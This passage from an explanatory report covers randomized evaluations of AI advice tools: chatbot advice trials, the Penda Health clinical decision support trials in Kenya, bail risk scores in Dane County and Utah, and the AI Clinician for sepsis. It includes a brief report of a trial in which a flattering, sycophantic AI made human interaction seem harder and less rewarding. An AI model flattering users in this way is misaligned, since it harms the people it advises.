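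People who followed the advice improved more than people who did not, by 0.11 on the same score, but the gap was at least as large (0.17) in the control group, which had received advice about things like hobbies. A company with data only on its own users might report the 0.11 as a benefit of its advice. As with the inert pills in the Coronary Drug Project, the gap may come from differences between people who follow advice and people who don't, such as how ready they are to make changes. But hobby advice is not an inert pill, so it is also possible that acting on almost any reasonable suggestion improves people's mood.

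Following advice, liking it and benefiting from it are therefore separate outcomes:

- **Following** is what people do after receiving the advice. In the UK trial, the measure was their own report, and some may have done the same thing without the chatbot. Someone who reports following advice to exercise more may already have planned to.
- **Liking** is what people think of the advice. Participants who had followed it rated how much better it had made them feel about one point higher, on a five-point scale, than those who had not. The difference was the same for hobby advice.
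- **Benefiting** is the effect of the advice on how people fare, which neither of the other two measures.

High uptake helps only if the advice is good. The low performers in Kenya seem to have acted on the adviser's suggestions, and their businesses did worse.

The comparison group also matters for measuring harm. In each group in the UK trial, about 6% to 8% of participants had noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety by the follow-up. Without a comparison group, those cases could have looked like harm from the chatbot. The similar rates don't prove that the chatbot harmed nobody, because harms and benefits could have cancelled out here too. The trial also used an additional safety filter to block potentially harmful replies, and most chatbot users would not have had that filter.

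The trial doesn't show whether a conversation about a personal problem is better than no conversation, because every participant talked to a chatbot. Three weeks may also be too short for career advice to produce results, and a general well-being score might not reflect a benefit such as a treated knee injury.

### Longer use and specialised chatbots

Some trials of chatbots built for a particular purpose have found benefits. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people had a single session with a chatbot that helped them rethink their beliefs about a breakup. Among the 173 who answered a survey a month later, distress scores had fallen by 9.8 points in the chatbot group and 7.3 points in the control group, so almost three-quarters of the chatbot group's improvement would probably have happened anyway. The remaining 2.6 points are a real but modest sign of benefit. The difference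 was smaller than it had been after a week, and the researchers treated the one-month analysis as exploratory.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports small gains in positive feelings and belonging from a well-being app for students. When participants were asked what using the app was like, 58% described an improvement in their well-being. These comments show that people liked the app, but the evidence that it helped comes from the randomized comparison.

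Other trials in 2026 measured the effects of repeatedly asking AI for advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) assigned 1,400 American adults to an agreeable, flattering AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. The flattering AI made dealing with other people seem harder and less rewarding, an effect that would not show up in ratings of the advice itself.

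In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. Some were assigned personal topics, some were assigned impersonal topics, and others chose their own. Emotional support worked better only for people who had chosen it, which may partly reflect differences between people who seek support from an AI and people who don't. The conversations changed participants' preferences about whom to confide in even when they had not chosen emotional support.

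In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind gave 992 people AI relationship advice on five consecutive days and varied whether the AI had information about them. Over those days, repeated use had a larger effect than personalization on how competent, useful and close the AI seemed. However, everyone in the trial used an AI, so only the effect of personalization comes from a randomized comparison. The effect of repeated use comes from comparing the same people's answers over time. The same method was used to credit the Millennium Villages project with a rise in mobile phone ownership that was happening across Kenya.

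## An AI second opinion in Kenyan clinics: better decisions, no measurable change in outcomes

Penda Health runs 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and often no doctor to consult. In 2025 Penda gave some of these clinicians AI Consult, a tool that sends their notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o as they write. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red pop-up warns of a possible serious error and stays until the clinician acknowledges it, but the clinician still makes every decision.

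*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 of the clinics. Penda had randomly given the tool to half the clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians, who knew nothing about the tool, read the notes from 5,666 visits and marked errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The physicians found treatment errors in more than half the visits without the tool, so the 13% reduction amounts to one treatment error avoided in every 14 visits.

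Physicians often disagreed about whether the same notes contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement tends to make a real difference look smaller, so it is unlikely to have created this one. A bigger concern is that the physicians saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones.

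Penda also called patients eight days after their visits. Among the 39% who answered, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper.

### The randomized trial

A trial designed to measure patient outcomes began four days after that study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with the tool (52) or without it (51), and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Patients did not know whether their clinician had the tool.

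The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or hospital care, and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted as treatment failures, without knowing who had used the AI.

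Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). The table gives adjusted odds ratios. The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of non-failures, and a ratio below 1 means lower odds with the AI.

| Measure | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days (lower is better) | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
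| Hospitalization or death (lower is better) | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |
| Rating of diagnosis (higher is better) | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Rating of notes (higher is better) | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 |
| Rating of treatment plan (higher is better) | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Correct antibiotic use for fever (higher is better) | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |

The ratings come from the same panel, which reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. An odds ratio of 1.7 is a substantial improvement. If half of the ordinary treatment plans reached a given standard, about 63% of the AI-assisted plans would reach it.

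### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

The raw failure rates give an odds ratio of 1.08, slightly worse with the AI, but the adjusted ratio of 0.77 suggests 23% lower odds of failure. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw rates, 2.2% with the AI and 2.0% without it, while NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* gives the adjusted result, a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant.

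The figures can conflict because the researchers randomized clinicians, so each clinician's patients all entered the same arm of the trial. This split some clinics very unevenly. The Pipeline clinic had 585 patients in the control group and 90 in the AI group, while Zimmerman had 401 and 1,088.

The next table combines those real patient numbers with invented failure rates. In this example, failure is four times as common at Zimmerman as at Pipeline, and the AI cuts it by a quarter at both.

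| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 1.0% of 585 | 0.75% of 90 |
| Zimmerman | 4.0% of 401 | 3.0% of 1,088 |
| Both clinics | 2.2% of 986 | 2.8% of 1,178 |

The AI helps at each clinic but looks harmful overall, because most patients in the AI group came from the clinic with more failures. The arithmetic is the same as for the marathon runners, although here the imbalance arose in a randomized trial. Randomly assigning only 103 clinicians could still leave a large imbalance by chance. Korom and colleagues' study had less of this problem because Penda divided the clinicians at each clinic between the two groups.

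The adjusted estimate of 0.77 is the better one because it allows for differences between clinics and between clinicians, and limits the influence of any one clinician with an unusual number of failures. It is still uncertain, because the trial recorded only 196 failures, fewer than two per clinician, which is too few to show much about how clinicians differed. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI, but they are not independent, because the model pulls each one towards the overall average.

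Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool led to 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The adjusted result is about three times as likely if the tool cuts failures by a quarter as if it does nothing. This likelihood ratio, the measure introduced at the start of this report, is some evidence of a benefit but well short of 20 to 1.

### From alert to action

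The tool could help patients only if its advice was sound and clinicians acted on it. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. It rated 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree and was neutral about the rest.

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their choice justified in only 28.4% of cases and objected to it in the other 71.6%. Even if the panel objected to every full acceptance and every outright rejection, it must also have objected to at least half of the partial acceptances. Since the panel thought most of the advice was good, it probably wanted clinicians to follow more of it.

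Following all of the tool's advice would not be ideal either. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,469 records from an earlier version of the tool and found actively harmful advice in 115 of them. In 67 of those, the harmful advice reached the clinician's final notes. Nearly all the guidance matched local guidelines, yet clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of all the records.

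Coaching may help. In the 2025 study, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups initially ended with a red alert unresolved. In the group without the tool, the software recorded alerts without showing them to clinicians. Penda then coached clinicians and told them how they compared with their colleagues, and the rate in the AI group fell to 20%. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards. Penda had also fixed slow software during that first month, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement. The 2026 trial added no incentives to use the tool.

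### Intention-to-treat

In an intention-to-treat analysis, Agweyu and colleagues counted patients in the AI group if their clinician had been assigned the tool, even if it raised no alert or the clinician did not respond to one. Comparing visits by whether clinicians followed the advice would bring back the problem seen in the Coronary Drug Project, because clinicians who follow it may be more careful in other ways.

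The result is the effect of giving clinicians the tool. If the tool makes no difference in visits where it does not change the care, then

effect of having the tool = share of visits in which it changes care × average effect in those visits.

If the tool changes care in half of all visits and lowers the failure rate in those visits from 2% to 1%, the overall rate falls only to 1.5%. An analyst can reverse the calculation by dividing the trial's estimate by one half, which turns 5 fewer failures per 1,000 into 10 fewer. But this also doubles the range, which then runs from 26 fewer to 2 more, so the evidence that the tool works is no stronger.

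Contact between the groups may have diluted the effect further. Clinicians from both groups worked in the same clinics, and one clinician in the 2025 study said better notes had "a ripple effect on non users of AI". A software error also briefly gave some control clinicians access to the tool.

The analysis was not strictly intention-to-treat, because it left out 306 patients who had seen clinicians from both groups and 254 who had seen more than one clinician from the same group. Such handovers happen after assignment, so excluding them can bias the comparison. The 254 were split almost evenly between the groups, and the exclusions probably made little difference.

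### How many patients it would take

For a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number of patients in each group is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the AI. A fall from 2% to 1% requires about 2,300 patients per group. A fall from 2% to 1.5% requires

7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) / 0.005² ≈ 10,800 per group.

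The researchers had planned for the failure rate to fall from 2% to 1%, which in hindsight was optimistic. If 13% fewer treatment errors meant 13% fewer failures, the rate would fall only to 1.74%, and detecting that drop would take about 43,000 patients per group.

These figures treat patients as independent, but patients who see the same clinician share that clinician's habits and often come from the same neighbourhood. The tenth patient therefore adds less information than the first. Statisticians allow for this clustering by multiplying the sample size by a design effect:

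design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are. Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, which implies a ρ of about 0.0056. The 10,800 patients per group then become 16,200. On the same assumption, the 9,347 patients in the main analysis were worth about 6,200 independent ones. That gave the trial only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5%.

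Running the trial for longer in the same clinics would not have solved the problem, because the design effect rises with m, the number of patients each clinician sees. With ρ at 0.0056, 103 clinicians can never provide more information than about 18,300 independent patients would, and detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% requires 21,600. To provide that much information, a trial would need about 360 clinicians with 90 patients each, more than three times as many clinicians as took part.

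The most serious outcomes are rarer still. In the trial, 17 patients in the control group and 14 in the AI group went to hospital or died. Agweyu and colleagues say a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such events. One of them, Bilal Mateen, told NPR it would need about 139,000. The formula above gives a similar total of about 143,000 to detect a 23% fall in events this rare, before allowing for clustering.

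### Two readings of the result

The tool may have helped patients, but too little for the trial to detect. Most people who visit a primary-care clinic recover whether or not the clinician makes a mistake. If one treatment error in 20 leads to a failure within two weeks, then avoiding one error in every 14 visits would prevent about 4 failures per 1,000 patients, close to the trial's estimate of 5.

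Researchers who study hospital quality have long known that care can differ between hospitals without a clear difference in outcomes. *Assessing the quality of care*, an editorial in a medical journal, describes how Mant and Hicks compared two fictional hospitals, one of which made much better use of proven treatments for heart attacks. Even under ideal conditions, death rates were a poor guide to which hospital gave better care. That argument relies on earlier trials showing that those treatments save lives, and nobody has shown that care rated higher by Penda's panel does the same.

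Older decision-support software has a mixed record. A review of its use for kidney injury, *Effect of clinical decision support systems on clinical outcome*, pooled five studies with 30,791 patients and found 14% lower odds of death, although the studies' results varied considerably. For cancer care, *The Effect of Higher Level Computerized Clinical Decision Support Systems* found better adherence to guidelines but no evidence of better clinical outcomes.

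The tool may instead have improved clinicians' notes more than their care. GPT-4.1's ratings of the notes from the 2025 study showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, while physicians' ratings showed a 13% reduction. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because a language model had already checked the notes in the AI group. Clinicians may have learned to write notes that such a model rates highly. The 2026 trial also found no clear improvement in several parts of care, including antibiotic prescribing for fever and the treatment of high blood pressure. However, some of those comparisons involved few patients. Spending on antibiotics also fell by about 15 cents per patient, so the tool seems to have changed some prescriptions.

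The best evidence for the paperwork reading comes from Nigeria. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) asked community health workers at two clinics to draft a care plan for each patient and revise it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

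The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. But the physicians found at least one error in 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones. The revised plans omitted slightly fewer necessary drugs and included more useless tests. The feedback did not lead health workers to order tests for more of the patients whose laboratory results showed malaria, anaemia or a urinary infection.

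Academic physicians also reviewed the notes for 59 of the patients without meeting them. They judged that the feedback had cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. For the same 59 patients, the physicians who had examined them put the reduction at 4 points, which could easily be chance. The gap is consistent with written notes making the improvement in care look larger than it was.

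The Nigerian study is not conclusive, because the researchers chose those 59 cases for their large or changed harm ratings. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic physicians may have understood the long-term risks better, or the clinic physicians may have known which patients would manage more aggressive treatment. The health workers in Nigeria also had less training than Penda's clinical officers. Even so, the study makes the panel's ratings in Kenya much weaker evidence that patients were better off.

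### What would separate them

Researchers could repeat the Nigerian design at Penda by having a second clinician examine a random sample of patients and order laboratory tests before seeing any notes. If the tool improves only the notes, its advantage should mostly disappear when the person judging the care has examined the patient.

A trial could also focus on visits that trigger a red alert. Researchers could identify these in both groups, because Penda's software can run silently for control clinicians. Suppose that 40% of visits trigger a red alert, that the failure rate in those visits is the usual 2%, and that they account for the whole fall in the overall rate from 2% to 1.5%. The rate in red-alert visits would then drop to 0.75%. Detecting that takes about 1,400 such patients per group, or 3,400 patients of all kinds, instead of 10,800. But clinicians learn from the tool. In the 2025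 study, the share of visits in the AI group whose first alert was red fell from 45% to 35%, so over time the red-alert visits in the two groups would stop being comparable. Researchers could limit this by using only the first few weeks, or by defining high-risk visits from information recorded before the clinician writes anything, such as age and vital signs.

Better outcome measures would help too. A return visit counted as a failure if symptoms had not cleared up, but a careful clinician may tell more patients to come back. Whether patients seek care elsewhere can be equally misleading. In the 2025 study, patients who received inappropriate drugs were less likely to do so (7.9%, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate drugs), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

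Fourteen days is also too short to capture some of the largest benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told NPR about a baby who seemed to have a cold. The tool advised checking the heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. Njeri said the child would have gone home without the alert. A benefit like that might take years to appear and would be too rare to change an average. High blood pressure is common enough to study, and a trial could measure it several months later. Such a trial could be much smaller than one that counts hospitalizations or deaths, because a blood-pressure reading provides information about every patient, not only the few who have a crisis.

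## Risk scores for judges: when the decision hides the outcome

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant can go home until trial. Critics say cash bail discriminates against people with little money, and some states are replacing it with risk scores, according to *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026). Dozens of jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment, a points formula based on the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of new criminal activity, and a warning flag for violence. A local formula turns these into a recommendation, which the judge can ignore.

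PBS Wisconsin described one such hearing in Dane County. The defendant had three pending cases and had missed a court date. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash, and the defence asked for a signature bond, which lets a defendant go free on a promise to return. The court commissioner, who does a judge's job at these hearings, called it "a close call" and followed the score's recommendation of a signature bond. If the commissioner had set bail the defendant could not pay, nobody would have learned whether the defendant would have come back to court.

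### Selective labels

In this problem, which researchers call selective labels, the records contain an outcome only for cases in which the judge made a particular decision. In the invented example below, 1,000 defendants come before one judge, and 200 of them have high risk scores. The judge also hears information that isn't included in the score, such as whether a defendant has a job and family nearby, and uses it well.

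| Score | Judge's decision | Defendants | Would miss court if released | Do the records show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Detain | 100 | 80 | No |
| High | Release | 100 | 20 | Yes |
| Low | Release | 800 | 80 | Yes |

If the judge released everyone in the high-risk group, 50% would miss court. But the judge has detained most of those who would have missed it, so only 20% of the released high-risk defendants do. The rate among released low-risk defendants is 10%, which makes the score look like a weaker guide than it is.

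The records are also misleading about the judge. About 11% of the people this judge releases miss court. A stricter judge who detained all 200 high-risk defendants would look better, with a rate of 10%, even though 80 of the 100 extra people in jail would have turned up for trial.

### Lenient and strict judges in New York

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) partly got around this problem using New York City bail records from 2008 to 2013. They trained an algorithm to predict which defendants would get into trouble if released. They could compare it with the judges because cases were assigned to judges more or less at random and some judges released many more people than others.

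Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, of whom 15 miss court, and a strict judge releases 80, of whom 11 miss court. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90 and treat the ten whom the algorithm rates as riskiest as if they had been detained. If six of those ten missed court, nine absences remain among the other 80 people, two fewer than the strict judge had. Every outcome in this calculation is on record, because the extra detentions are chosen only from people whom the lenient judge released.

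The method can't show what would happen if the algorithm released people whom the lenient judge had jailed. It also tests the algorithm together with the lenient judge, who has already jailed ten people for reasons that may not be in the algorithm's data.

Kleinberg and colleagues' best-known figures come from simulations in which the algorithm makes all the decisions. In one, crime fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail. In another, the number in jail fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Violent crime also fell, and the algorithm could reduce racial disparities at the same time, so the gains did not come from ignoring other things that judges care about. But the simulations rely on assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so their results are less secure than those from the comparison between judges.

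In a later study, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Both studies suggest that judges could do better, but neither shows that giving them a risk score would improve their decisions.

### The Dane County trial

Dane County tested that directly, with researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how a clerk numbered the cases as they arrived. Staff gave the commissioner a printout of the scores and the recommendation in even-numbered cases, and the commissioner decided the odd-numbered ones without them. Nobody outside the clerk's office knew which number was next, so the assignment was effectively random.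 The trial covered cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 and followed each for two years.

Griffin, Danser and colleagues published the final results in January 2024 in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The score moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner saw the score and 58% when the commissioner did not. But 28% of defendants in the group with the score had new criminal activity, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly either.

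The county expanded its use of the score before the results were known. In *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that from January 2020 staff would print the score for every eligible defendant in custody. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* still describes the score as in use.

Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations for the lack of effect. One is that the score was poor at separating risky defendants from safe ones. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail before their cases ended, those with high scores missed court only slightly more often than those with low scores. Because of selective labels, this comparison may understate the score's accuracy, as in the invented table. The distortion is probably smaller here, because about three-quarters of defendants received signature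 bonds and some of the others paid their bail.

The other explanation is that bail changes few people's behaviour. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not under cash bail. Among defendants who scored 5, the score moved 13 in every 100 from signature bonds to cash bail. If 5% of those moved respond to bail, the change prevents misconduct by about one in 150 defendants with that score, far too few for the trial to detect.

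Results elsewhere are similar. In *Man and machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the research on courts and finds that AI advice has so far changed judges' bail and sentencing decisions only modestly, if at all.

### The judge with and without the score

Outcomes can stay the same while decisions get better or worse, so Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) evaluated the decisions themselves in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*. They used 1,891 first arrests from the trial, about 40% of its cases. They counted two kinds of error: false negatives, where someone given a signature bond was rearrested, and false positives, where someone given cash bail would not have been rearrested on a signature bond.

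Nobody can identify a false positive from the records, because nobody sees what a defendant with cash bail would have done on a signature bond. But the trial can show whether the score made false positives more or less common. The table below applies the argument to counts of new criminal activity from a 12-month follow-up, which Imai and colleagues published in 2020.

| Decision and behaviour | Without the score (943 cases) | With the score (948 cases) | Change |
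|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new criminal activity (false negative) | 22.4% | 21.3% | −1.1 points |
| Signature bond, no new criminal activity | 52.4% | 53.1% | +0.7 points |
| Cash bail, would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond (false positive) | unknown | unknown | −0.7 points |
| Cash bail, would have had new criminal activity on a signature bond | unknown | unknown | +1.1 points |

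Because assignment was random, both groups contain the same share, apart from chance, of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Each of these people receives either a signature bond or cash bail, so the second and third rows must add up to the same total in both groups. If the second row rises by 0.7 points, the third must fall by the same amount, even though the third row's level is unknown.

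The changes in the two kinds of error add up to 1.7 points fewer wrong decisions with the score. A rough 95% interval runs from 9 points fewer to 5.5 points more, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using slightly updated data and adjusting for defendants' characteristics, found no significant change in either kind of error.

This argument requires no theory of how judges decide, but it holds only if the score affects defendants solely through the choice between a signature bond and cash bail. At the hearing that PBS Wisconsin described, the commissioner mentioned the score aloud, but hearing it is unlikely to change how a defendant behaves. Supervision is a bigger concern, because the score came with a recommendation on that too. If commissioners who saw the score ordered closer supervision for some of the people they released, a signature bond came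 with different supervision in the two groups, and the subtraction is no longer exact.

The same commissioners also decided cases both with and without the score, so seeing it in some cases may have changed how they decided the others. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests, partly to limit this spillover. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County design to simulate how biases in judges' responses to a score can distort the measured effect.

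### The score on its own

A county might also want to know how the score would perform if it made the decisions. The trial didn't test this, so the answer depends partly on outcomes that nobody observed. In the 943 cases decided without the score, following its recommendations would have meant cash bail for 344 people, but the commissioners set it for 238.

The score and the commissioner are right or wrong together when they agree, so only the 284 disagreements matter for comparing them. In 195 of these, the score recommended cash bail but the commissioner gave a signature bond, and the records show how those people behaved. In the other 89, the commissioner set cash bail against the score's recommendation, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved on a signature bond.

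Suppose that 60 of the 195 had new criminal activity, about the rate among everyone who received a signature bond. The other 135 would then be false positives that the score would have made and the commissioner avoided. The commissioner may have made up to 89 false positives that the score would have avoided. Even if the commissioner made all 89, the score would still make 135 − 89 = 46 more, so the missing outcomes can't change which of the two is harsher on people who would have stayed out of trouble.

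The missing outcomes can change whether the score or the commissioner makes fewer errors overall. The score avoids 60 false negatives in the first set of cases but may add up to 89 in the second. In total, it could make between 14 fewer errors than the commissioner and 164 more. The other half of the trial helps narrow this range. Commissioners who saw the score overruled its recommendation of a signature bond less often, in 70 cases, so fewer outcomes are missing.

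Ben-Michael and colleagues' results follow this pattern. For new criminal activity, the score alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioners' own decisions, with no clear difference in false negatives. The commissioners' decisions are preferable if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in new criminal activity. Below that ratio, it is unclear which is better, and the score was not clearly better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

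The same records can test any other rule, because the evaluator needs only the rule's recommendation in each case. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, which also recommended unnecessary cash bail more often than the commissioners did. But Llama 3 is far behind current models and saw only the score's nine inputs, so the result is weak evidence of what AI could do now. The trial data are public, so researchers could repeat the test with a newer model.

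### Judging the advice or the decision

A county deciding whether to show judges the score needs to compare their decisions with and without it, while a county considering letting a formula set bail needs to compare judges' decisions with those the score alone would produce. The two comparisons can give different answers. In Dane County, the score alone would have been too harsh, but showing it to commissioners did no measurable harm, partly because they still went against it in about a quarter of cases. Excellent advice would also appear useless in a trial if judges ignored it.

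The balance can also differ between places. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 cases from a similar trial in Utah, where the judges were harsher than the score. In 53% of all cases decided without the score, the judges set cash bail where it would have recommended release. When they had the score, the share was 46%.

The Utah paper also questions what counts as a correct decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would be rearrested on a signature bond. Some of those people would also be rearrested under cash bail, so setting it would not prevent the rearrest. Other defendants might be rearrested only if the judge sets cash bail, for example because they lose a job while in jail. A judge who wants to prevent crime needs to know how the defendant would behave under each decision, but a risk score predicts behavior under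 only one.

Estimating both takes more than random assignment of the score. As in the job-training studies, the researchers also have to assume unconfoundedness, here of the judge's decision. That is plausible in Utah, where judges decided from written files without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the same files. It is less plausible in Dane County, where lawyers told commissioners things the researchers never saw. The Dane County estimate that bail deters only 5% of defendants also needs assumptions beyond random assignment, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison of outcomes.

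### Rearrest as a measure of crime

All these analyses of new criminal activity rely on police records. In Utah, "new criminal activity" means that police arrested or cited the defendant for an offence that can carry jail time. Many offences never lead to an arrest, and police sometimes arrest people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose that 20% of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence, but police catch half the offenders in the first and a quarter in the second. The recorded rates will be 10% and 5%. A score that rates people from the first neighbourhood as riskier will look accurate, although it predicts only where police make more arrests.

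Random assignment partly answers this objection. Police have no reason to treat defendants differently based on whether a commissioner saw a score, so they should catch about the same share of offenders in both groups. The lack of a difference in rearrests is therefore reasonable evidence that the score had no large effect on crime.

That reply does not work for the comparison with the score alone. If police caught only half the offenders in the example above, 120 of the 195 people would have committed offences, not 60. Only 75 of the score's cash bail recommendations would then have been unnecessary, fewer than the 89 false positives the commissioner might have made. Missed court dates are a better check, because the court records them itself. In a 2024 preprint of their paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score alone would also have led to more unnecessary cash bail by that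 measure, so the evidence that it was too harsh does not depend on how many offenders the police catch.

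## Sepsis treatment advice scored on old hospital records: how off-policy evaluation works

The bail researchers could test a formula on old cases because each case came down to one decision. In intensive care, doctors may change a patient's treatment every few hours for days, and they learn whether the patient survives only after the last decision. The most studied example is sepsis, in which a severe infection leads to life-threatening organ failure, often with dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors raise the pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too much fluid can build up in the lungs, and vasopressors can deprive tissues of blood. Doctors vary widely in how much of each they give, so hospital records show what happened to similar patients after different treatments and might be used to learn better treatment.

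### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) made the best-known attempt in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. Their AI Clinician learned only from records and never treated a patient.

The researchers took up to 72 hours of data from each of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital and divided it into four-hour steps. At each step, a clustering algorithm used 48 variables, such as blood pressure and laboratory results, to put the patient into one of 750 states. The treatment at each step was one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, with five levels of each. The researchers counted how often patients moved from one state to another under each treatment, leaving out changes seen fewer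 than five times. They then calculated which treatments had the highest expected reward, with +100 for a patient who survived 90 days and −100 for one who died.

They tested the resulting policy on 79,073 admissions at 128 other American hospitals, using death in hospital as the outcome because those records did not cover 90 days. They estimated the value of the AI Clinician's policy at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients received vasopressors 17% of the time, which would have risen to 30% under the AI Clinician's recommendations.

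With these rewards, a value of V corresponds to a death rate of roughly (100 − V)/200. The conversion is approximate because the model gives later outcomes slightly less weight. It implies that about 22% of patients would die under the doctors' policy and 8% under the AI Clinician's. That would be an extraordinary improvement in a disease for which, as Komorowski and colleagues pointed out, 10 to 15 years of attempts to find new treatments had failed.

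### Lower mortality where the doses matched

The researchers also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given doses close to the AI Clinician's recommendations. Mortality rose as doses went further above or below the recommendations, so the graph was U-shaped.

This comparison is confounded, because doctors give larger doses to sicker patients. Suppose doctors give no vasopressor to 700 patients, of whom 70 die, and a high dose to 300 much sicker patients, of whom 120 die but 150 would have died without the drug. A rule that recommends no vasopressor for anyone will look excellent, because mortality is 10% among patients whose treatment matched the rule and 40% among the others. Yet 30 more patients would have died if doctors had followed the rule.

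Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, showed that this happens with real records. They drew the same graph for a policy learned from the Boston data, one that chose treatments at random and one that never treated anyone. All three gave U-shaped curves, and the curves for vasopressors were indistinguishable. One reason is that most recorded doses are small and a few are very large. On the scale of the graph, every dose level except the highest is close to zero, so the curve mainly shows that patients who received large doses were more likely to die.

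The graph also averaged the gaps between each patient's actual and recommended doses over the whole stay, so a patient who received a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match. The AI Clinician's developers have since acknowledged this.

### Weighting a single decision

Off-policy evaluation also relies on cases in which the doctors did what the new policy recommends, but it weights those cases to represent all the patients. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients. Doctors gave treatment A to 800, of whom 456 recovered, and treatment B to 200, of whom 144 recovered. The hospital wants to know how many would have recovered if everyone had received B.

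If every patient had the same 20% chance of receiving B, each patient who did so stands for 1/0.2 = 5 patients. Those who received A get a weight of zero, and the estimated recovery rate under "always B" is

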